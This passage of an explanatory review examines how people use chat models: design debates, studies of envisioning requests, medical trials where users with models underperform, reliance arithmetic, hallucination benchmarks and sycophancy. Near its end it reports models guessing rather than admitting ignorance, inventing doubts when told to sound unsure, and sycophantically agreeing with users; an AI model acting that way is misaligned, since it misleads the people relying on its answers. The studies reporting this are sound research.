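
The students found both models less demanding than Google. They also had a better idea of what their partner was doing, probably because both partners could see every question and answer. But they didn't finish sooner. Of the 80 students, 23 said the model that searched was slow, and 13 complained about its clarifying questions. Thirty said they had little confidence in the model that answered from memory or missed having sources. The students rated the plain list of search results most reliable.

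The lower richness scores are weak evidence that the models made the reports worse. The gap is only about a third of a point, and the paper doesn't mark it as statistically significant. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the grading. The researchers also limited the length of the models' answers, so a student who copied one had less material than a student who copied from a web page. The wording measure probably makes the models look better than they should, because a report pasted from an answer written for one pair would share little wording with anyone else's.

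### Pointing, delegating and Dijkstra's objection

Dan could move the furniture around the on-screen floor plan himself, or he could state what he wants and leave the layout to a program. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated which of these approaches software should take.

Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want to change, see the result at once and can easily undo it. He argued that this keeps people in control, so they can take responsibility for what they do. It also lets them find things nobody thought to look for. His group plotted 4,700 young offenders by their age and how long they had waited for a decision about their treatment. Some of the dots formed unexpected lines, which were groups of people brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman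 doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

Pattie Maes replied that people have too much to keep track of and often no training, so they have to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want someone else to do it. Her group had built agents that traded second-hand goods on people's behalf. Someone could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept as little as $9 and take up to two months to sell it. Maes was happy to give up control over details, as long as users could understand the agent and take back control when they wanted it.

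Shneiderman later used a story to argue against delegation. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague used that camera to photograph the debate, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, the manufacturer and himself, since he hadn't explained the camera. The same could happen when a model works as its designers intended but the user doesn't know what they intended.

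Maes considered the two approaches complementary, and combining them seems better for the floor plan than using either alone. The model could propose three layouts, and Dan could drag the sofa around in the one he liked best. Both debaters thought speech had limited uses. Shneiderman argued that speaking takes up short-term memory people need to solve the problem. Maes thought speech was ambiguous but useful alongside pointing, so Dan could say "keep this corner clear" while he moved the desk.

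Shneiderman also said that natural language had not succeeded as a way of using computers, and named several products that had disappeared. Chat models have since proved him wrong about its prospects. An earlier objection by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra is harder to dismiss. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he questioned whether a machine that took instructions in ordinary language would save people any work. He argued that an interface does more than divide a fixed amount of work between person and machine, because communicating across it adds work.

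Dijkstra also thought people were wrong to see formal notation, such as algebra or a programming language, as a burden. Following its few simple rules excludes many kinds of nonsense. In ordinary language, it is easy to write nonsense without noticing. For example, "Put the desk and the sofa side by side under the window" sounds sensible even if they don't fit because the desk is 1.6 metres wide, the sofa 2.2 and the wall 3.6. On a plan drawn to scale, they would visibly overlap.

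One reply is that ordinary language can express goals that no menu foresees. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a model to rewrite an appliance's installation instructions for a five-year-old. A drawing program is also unlikely to have a button that makes a living room feel less like a waiting room. People can also start without learning a set of commands. With conventional software, they have to work out which actions will achieve their goal, while with a chat model they mostly have to describe it.

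These replies explain why people use chat models, but the communication work that Dijkstra described remains. About half of the Claude conversations in the friction study contained friction, often because the request was incomplete. A good compromise may be to let people state goals in ordinary language and have the model turn them into something more formal, such as a scale plan, where mistakes are easier to see. Dijkstra guessed that if computers had only ever accepted ordinary language, computer scientists would have spent their time working towards a formal system.

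### Knowing what to ask for

An empty text box doesn't show users what a model can do, as the buttons on a calculator do. Subramonyam and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what task to give the model that it can do. For example, Dan may not realise that he could upload a photograph of the room. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output or whether it will meet the goal.

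Their main example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". In a fuller version, the user adds that Taylor is their best friend and is retiring, and asks for a warm five-minute toast with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. But the user may not decide on humour until they see a solemn draft. Revising over several turns can help, but people tend to fixate on the first examples they see. So Dan may keep adjusting the model's first layout when a completely different one would suit him better.

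This account is theoretical and doesn't measure how often each gap causes trouble. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review from May, still treats the gulf as a central challenge for designers. It describes narrowing the gulf with interfaces that give users more structure and with models that understand users better.

One way to add structure is to interview the user before the main model starts work. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAWNI, a system that researches the kind of task, asks the user several rounds of questions, and then writes a long prompt for the user to paste into an ordinary chat model. This follows the advice to give a model everything in one message.

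Sankar and colleagues tested PAWNI with only four people, each with a different complex task. All four rated the final output higher with PAWNI, and their average workload score fell from 39.6 to 21.7 out of 100. Each needed only one message to the chat model, compared with an average of 6.25 without PAWNI, but that message came after about 36 questions. The whole process took slightly longer on average with PAWNI (46.5 minutes against 44.0), and only one person finished faster.

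Even the better ratings are hard to interpret, because everyone worked without PAWNI on the first day and repeated the same task with it on the second, after they had already thought it through. The prompts also contained 91% of the items on a checklist of good prompt elements, up from 42%, but the designers had built the system to include such elements. Sankar and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't claim that its results generalise.

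One session suggests that such an interview might be most useful when a user's requirements conflict. A participant planning a 30-day trip had asked for something impossible, and PAWNI spent two of its five rounds of questions sorting this out. A system that only rewords prompts could not have done so, because only the traveller could decide which requirement to give up.

### Questions, suggestions or a finished answer

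PAWNI asks for facts and preferences that the model needs. Questions can also lead people to develop their own ideas, which the earlier sum about minutes saved and spent doesn't count as a benefit. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 people in the UK, who had to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and steering wheels. They assigned people at random to five groups, four of which used GPT-4.1:

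- In the question group, the model offered facts and analogies to prompt alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one the person chose.
- In the suggestion group, it offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the idea.
- In the rewriting group, people gave an idea of at most ten words and the model developed it by itself.
- In the plain chat group, people could use the model however they liked.
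- The last group had no AI.

Four people from a car maker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers used software to calculate how far each idea's meaning was from the average of the others in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own and how much mental effort it took.

| Group | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
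|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Rewriting by the model | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Plain chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Only questions and rewriting raised quality significantly above that of people working without AI. Rewriting scored slightly higher than questions, but the difference could be chance. Rewriting took the least effort, but it made the ideas more alike and left people feeling less ownership of them. Questions kept the ideas varied and left people feeling more ownership than rewriting did, though less than they felt without AI.

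Plain chat barely improved quality, even though it gave people the same model. Maier and colleagues suggest that people need experience with prompting to use chat well on a task like this, which is another instance of the problem of envisioning.

A sample of 20 conversations from each AI group suggests why questions helped. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it further. Those in the suggestion group mostly added small details or nothing. In the question group, everyone in the sample developed their idea substantially, and 40% also added something new. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the idea became a system for spotting threats.

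That example also shows a limitation of the experiment. The model had supplied a useful fact as well as a question, so questions alone may not explain the result. The groups also differed because the rewriting group had a ten-word limit, which left more of the work to the model.

Maier and colleagues removed that difference in a second experiment by limiting everyone's first idea to 15 words. This time, 640 people invented products for university students that would cost less than £40. Ideas were again better when the AI asked questions or rewrote them than when people worked without AI. Questions again led to more varied ideas than single-step rewriting, but not significantly more than a new version of rewriting in which people chose among the model's proposals in stages. Suggestions had narrowed the range of ideas in the first experiment but kept it wide in this one, so the best way to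 preserve variety may depend on the task.

Students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas from the question group averaged 2.51 and those from rewriting in stages 2.50, compared with 2.34 without AI. Single-step rewriting averaged 2.24, despite its high score for quality. According to the paper's discussion, single-step rewriting raised these ratings, but its reported average is lower than the average without AI.

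In both experiments, members of the public came up with creative ideas. Maier and colleagues warn that questions might get in the way in programming and other work where being correct matters more than being original. Participants also had to stay in one mode throughout, while real users can switch. Dan, for example, could have the model question him about how he uses the room, then let it draw the layout, and finally move the sofa himself. Maier and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures of modes.

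## Why a person using a capable model can do worse than the model alone

In the car-parts experiment, people who could use GPT-4.1 however they liked gained almost nothing from it. It is hard to tell where the benefit was lost when the task is to come up with a good idea, but easier when the task has a right answer, because researchers can check whether that answer came up in the conversation and whether the person then used it.

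Suppose Ruth has a sore calf after a long coach journey. She may have pulled a muscle, but she could also have a blood clot, which needs medical attention the same day. To learn this from a chat model, she has to notice that only one leg is swollen, and then mention it. The model has to work out what the swelling might mean and say so clearly. Ruth then has to act on that part of the reply rather than on the tips about rest and ice. If each of these five steps works nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have worked, her chance of getting it right is

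0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

At 80% per step, Ruth's chance would be 33%. A test that gives the model a full written description of the case covers only the model's two steps, so the model would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Even a model that never made a mistake would raise Ruth's chance only from 59% to 73%, because the other three steps are hers.

Real conversations offer more chances to reach the right answer than this example does, since the model can ask about swelling and Ruth may suspect a clot on her own. But the losses can be much larger than one in ten.

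### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured such losses in a randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing from self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

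In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. He has a stiff neck, and light bothers him. The underlying condition is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care. The description also covers his daily life and medical history, so participants have to decide what to mention.

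The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they based it on. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

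| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% in every group | Under 44.2% in every group |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

The control group's figures are estimates. Bean and colleagues report that its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of people using models. If people using models succeeded 34.5% of the time, their odds were 0.53, which puts the control group's odds at 0.93 and its success rate at about 48%. The four groups together chose the right course of action 43.0% of the time, and the control group didn't differ significantly from the others.

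People using a model were therefore worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The control group had the internet, so the trial shows that these models were no improvement on what people already did, not that a chat model is worse than no help at all. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness for £2.25, and some may not have bothered to list every condition they had considered. But that applied equally to the control group, so it doesn't explain why people with models did worse.

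### Where the information went missing

A relevant condition came up at some point in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+, or 68.6% on average. This makes it possible to split the loss in two:

94.9% × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 34%

The models averaged 94.9% when they had the whole scenario, and about 72% of that score when a person described the case instead. At most half of the remaining successes appeared in the person's final answer. The true share may be lower, since some people probably named a relevant condition that the model had never mentioned.

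The models made it hard to choose correctly, because they suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error for the three models overlap, however.

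To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, but nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One person held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions.

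The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the person gave more detail. In two others they focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common each problem is, but they show that either the person or the model could lose the information.

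Sometimes the user and the model are both at fault. Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only the second said that it came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the first person left out a crucial fact, which GPT-4o could have obtained with one question.

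### When the whole question is on the screen

Medical scenarios demand a lot of judgement about what to mention. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used a simpler task, with 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test of models' knowledge and reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others after talking to GPT-4o or to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to retype or rephrase it. The full collection has 7,336 conversations, including some from pilot studies, and the main analysis covers 650 people.

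The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main study. The "together" columns are for people who used the model without trying the question first.

| Subject | GPT-4o: person alone | GPT-4o: model alone | GPT-4o: together | Llama: person alone | Llama: model alone | Llama: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
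| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 14 to 29 points, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone. People using Llama roughly matched the model in maths and did far better than it on moral scenarios, where it did poorly alone. As a result, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from about 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them. Someone choosing between the models by their test scores would expect a much larger advantage from GPT-4o than its users would get.

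The model's score alone did not reliably predict how well people would do with it, because they sometimes improved the result and sometimes made it worse. Only 34% of conversations resembled a standard test, with the person typing the question almost word for word and then submitting the model's answer.

The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had got the question right in all 50 tries. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, so in most cases the person had no right answer to accept or reject. A common cause was that the person asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages are approximate.

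People also correctly answered some questions that the model nearly always got wrong by itself. In almost half of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, probably because the person's wording helped. In the rest, the person found the right answer without the model giving it.

Some participants answered each question alone first and then again with the model. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. These two rates lead to a simple formula:

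accuracy together = right alone × (1 − share spoiled) + wrong alone × share corrected

For high-school maths with GPT-4o, this gives 0.41 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.54 = 69%, and the people who answered first scored 73%. The match is partly luck, because the two rates are averages over all subjects and both models. Testing a model alone measures neither rate. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if the two accuracies had really been the same.

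The model's score when working alone also depends on the answer format. GPT-4o scored 85% on high-school maths when it could answer freely, but 49% when it had to reply with just a letter.

The losses came at different points in the two studies. In the medical trial, people failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received, while in *ChatBench* the losses usually occurred when the model hadn't given the right answer. The difference may be because a person can easily match the model's conclusion to one of the answers listed in a multiple-choice question, whereas a patient has to choose between unfamiliar names without a list.

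### Whether simulated users can replace people

Many studies of multi-turn conversation use a program as the user because tests with people are slow and expensive. Both of these studies checked whether a program is an adequate substitute for a person.

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

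The simulated patients' scores also did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. If real people's scores rose by one point for every extra point the simulated patients scored, the slope would be 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for conditions. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the widest uncertainty range reaches only about 0.6.

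Chang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of their questions and testing it on the other 159. The table shows, as correlations, how well three methods predicted which questions people would get right with each model.

| Prediction based on | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own accuracy | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| An untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
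| The trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user gave worse estimates than using no simulated user, mainly because it made too few human mistakes. Training improved the estimates a lot, though for Llama they were only a little better than using the model's own accuracy. The trained version's estimates were still off by 15 to 17 points on average. It had also learned from conversations with the same two models used in the test, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict people's results with a new model.

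Newer and larger models don't necessarily imitate people better. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users played customers in the same 165 service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and, when the agent made an error, tried something else instead of objecting. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people.

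How well simulated users match real ones depends on what researchers want to predict. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people learned maths or wrote documents with a model. When simulated users were given profiles of the real ones, the correlation between the two groups' ratings of the assistants reached about 0.7. Simulated ratings could help rank assistants, but they don't show whether a person got the right answer. The review *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that simulated users resemble some demographic and dialect groups more closely than others.

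A model that loses track of a patient, well-informed simulated user will probably have trouble with a real user too. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to find faults, but a poor way to estimate how many people would succeed.

### What better models could fix

The models in both studies date from 2024, and current ones have far more knowledge. The medical trial gives a rough idea of how much that would help. If the models had suggested a relevant condition in every conversation and people had still used only half of those suggestions, people would have scored about 50%, close to the control group. If the conversations had stayed the same but people had used every relevant suggestion, they would have scored 69%. So most of the loss would remain if a model only made better diagnoses. But a better model would probably also make fewer wrong suggestions, which would make the right one easier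 to pick out. The models had more room to improve on the course of action, which they got right only 56.3% of the time on their own.

A model can recover some of what people leave out by interviewing them more thoroughly. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chat model. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chat products do, and the other four made sure to gather more information. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version. All five used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from how the model conducted the interview. A stronger model might have improved accuracy further.

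That study counted a diagnosis as correct if it appeared among the model's five suggestions, whatever the user went on to believe. Only 1,228 people reported a professional's diagnosis that the researchers could compare with the model's. Some of them had received their diagnosis before the chat, so they may have described their symptoms more clearly. The study therefore supports asking more questions, but doesn't show that people left with a better understanding.

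Models from mid-2026 still often gave advice before they had the facts. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested an OpenAI chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four cases that start with a vague message. One, much like Ruth's, begins "leg sore maybe pulled it." All three models recommended treatment for a strained muscle before asking anything about a clot. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included home-care advice. Many of these replies also contained questions, but someone in pain might stop reading before reaching them.

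A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the number from 9 to 0, but it didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. In another case, a person who thinks they have food poisoning actually has diabetes and has skipped their insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each case just once per model and condition, so the results demonstrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

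Models can also misjudge urgency themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in written cases. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change if the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. A partial replication with other models from early 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), found that the failure rate depends partly on how the test presents the case, so the 52% figure may not hold in ordinary chats.

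Another large trial, Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, though people can feel prepared and still be wrong about their condition. The trial closest to a repeat of Bean's is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people, finished in July 2025 and compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine. According to Veeva's listing, it also compares people's answers with their first guess, which makes it possible to tell whether DeepSeek helped them at all, even if it helped no more than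 a search engine.

Even doctors, who know which symptoms matter and recognise the names of conditions, lose some of what a model offers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together didn't reliably beat the AI alone. The model can't remove this part of the loss by asking better questions, because it depends on how people decide which answers to believe.

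## How people judge a model's answers, and how models give way to people

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls accepting a model's wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. Patients in the medical trial who didn't act on a correct suggestion were underrelying on the model. Trust, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes as an attitude, is different from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. Ruth may distrust a model and still follow its advice because she is in a hurry.

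### The arithmetic of reliance

Three probabilities determine how well the pair does. Let a be the chance that the model is right, k the chance that the person ends up with the right answer when the model is right, and c the same chance when the model is wrong. Then

accuracy together = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Suppose Ruth asks a model 1,000 tax questions and it gets 900 right (a = 0.90). She keeps 95% of the right answers (k = 0.95), which is 855, and changes the other 45 to wrong ones. She also corrects 30 of the 100 wrong answers (c = 0.30). Together they get 885 right, fewer than the model's 900. If she kept 98% of the right answers, they would get 882 + 30 = 912 right, more than the model alone.

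Checking helps only if Ruth corrects more answers than she spoils, and this gets harder as the model improves. The table assumes she always corrects 30% of the model's mistakes.

| Model's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 answers | Mistakes Ruth corrects | Share of right answers she can spoil before checking does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 12.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% |

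Spoiling 2% of the right answers was good enough with the 90% model, but with the 99% model it would bring the pair's accuracy down to about 97%. Ruth would also have to examine about 333 answers for every mistake she corrected, up from 33. And she probably couldn't keep correcting 30% of the mistakes, because a better model's remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to notice.

She still has reason to question the model's answers. One of the three mistakes she corrects might have led to a large fine, while wrongly doubting an answer may lead only to a phone call to the tax office. Her doubt does harm when she replaces a right answer with her own guess, which she can avoid by looking the answer up. She can also save her checking for the questions that matter most, although, judging by the Claude logs, people seem to criticise the output less when the stakes are highest.

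People who override a model with guesses can end up slightly less accurate than the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions with a model's answer and explanation in front of them. They chose a different answer from the model's 18% of the time and were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%. That six-point gap would lower overall accuracy by about one point (0.18 × 6), and people did score slightly below the models, with 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% for Google's PaLM 2.

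### What readers can tell from fluent text

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from the text of a model's answer whether to doubt it. In their two main experiments, 301 people in the United States read questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probability it gave its answer and did not show to readers.

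One measure was how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, and the readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

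Readers were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose them. They wanted questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to better answers would have expected more. The models are also old, the newest being a small version of GPT-4o. But current models write at least as fluently, so judging them by their prose is probably still a problem.

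Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were right. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. People believed the long explanations most, but they scored only 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones when reading them, compared with 0.57 for the shortest kind. A long explanation from a colleague at least shows that they spent time on the question, but a model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

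A model's wording can also mislead when it doesn't indicate any level of confidence. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people interpret a plain statement as a confident one. If a model writes "The last train leaves at 22.40", Ruth will probably assume the time is reliable.

Explanations can also make people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, as they did in a large experiment described in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People in that experiment relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But people have to open the sources to check them, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. In product research tasks described in *The Decision to Verify*,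 people using a search tool based on a language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong.

### Stating doubt and thinking first

One remedy is for the model to include its uncertainty in its answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

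But people's own answers didn't become more accurate. Most people knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. They might have benefited if they could have looked things up, asked an expert or left the question blank.

Telling a model to sound unsure is risky because it may invent reasons for doubt. When asked about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

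People also respond differently depending on which part of an answer is marked as uncertain. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty about individual fragments of text, about the relationships an answer asserts, and about the answer as a whole. Marking fragments made people agree with the AI more, while the other two made them less sure of their own final answers. When the interface showed uncertainty about relationships, people also clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the displayed uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

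Warnings can also make people reject too much. The review of AI advisors describes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but in general none of them improved appropriate reliance. Ruth's tax questions show how this can happen. Suppose a warning leads her to correct 50% of the mistakes instead of 30%, but to keep only 90% of the right answers instead of 95%. The pair's accuracy becomes

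0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86

which is lower than the 0.885 they managed without the warning.

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this may curb overreliance but takes more effort. In *ChatBench*, people who first tried high-school maths questions alone did only slightly better with GPT-4o than those who went straight to the model, and the group that started alone had two attempts at each question.

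Thinking first gives Ruth something to compare with the model's answer. Suppose she gets 60% of tax questions right, the model gets 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, only the model will be right on 36 and only Ruth on 6. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model is six times as likely to be right as Ruth, so she shouldn't insist on her own answer. But she can use their disagreements to decide which questions to look up.

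### How often models guess

Ruth's job would be easier if the model answered "I don't know" instead of guessing. Most tests reward guessing, because they give marks for right answers and take none away for wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly.

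The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 20, its rate is 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%, although only a fifth of its replies were wrong.

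Leading models vary widely on this measure. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The questions are hard tests of factual recall, so these figures don't mean that half of a model's ordinary replies are wrong.

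The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other figures, it roughly shows what a user would see. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Right when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
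| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 70% | 68% | 22% | 76% |

The models that knew the most also guessed the most, so which model is more useful depends on whether the person can check its answers. Someone who looks up every answer loses little from a wrong guess and would get more right answers from Claude Opus 5.5 than from Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can't check would probably prefer Carbon, because its answers are much more likely to be true.

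Chat models can come to guess less often, but the rate hasn't fallen steadily. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the current version, the rate for OpenAI's best model then rose from 50% to 59% within a few weeks.

### How training on approval can teach agreement

A model can also give a wrong answer because the person seems to want it. This tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured it in different ways. Some count when a model agrees with false claims, while others count when it supports what the user did in a personal conflict or doesn't question how they describe a situation. A model might do well on one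 measure and badly on another.

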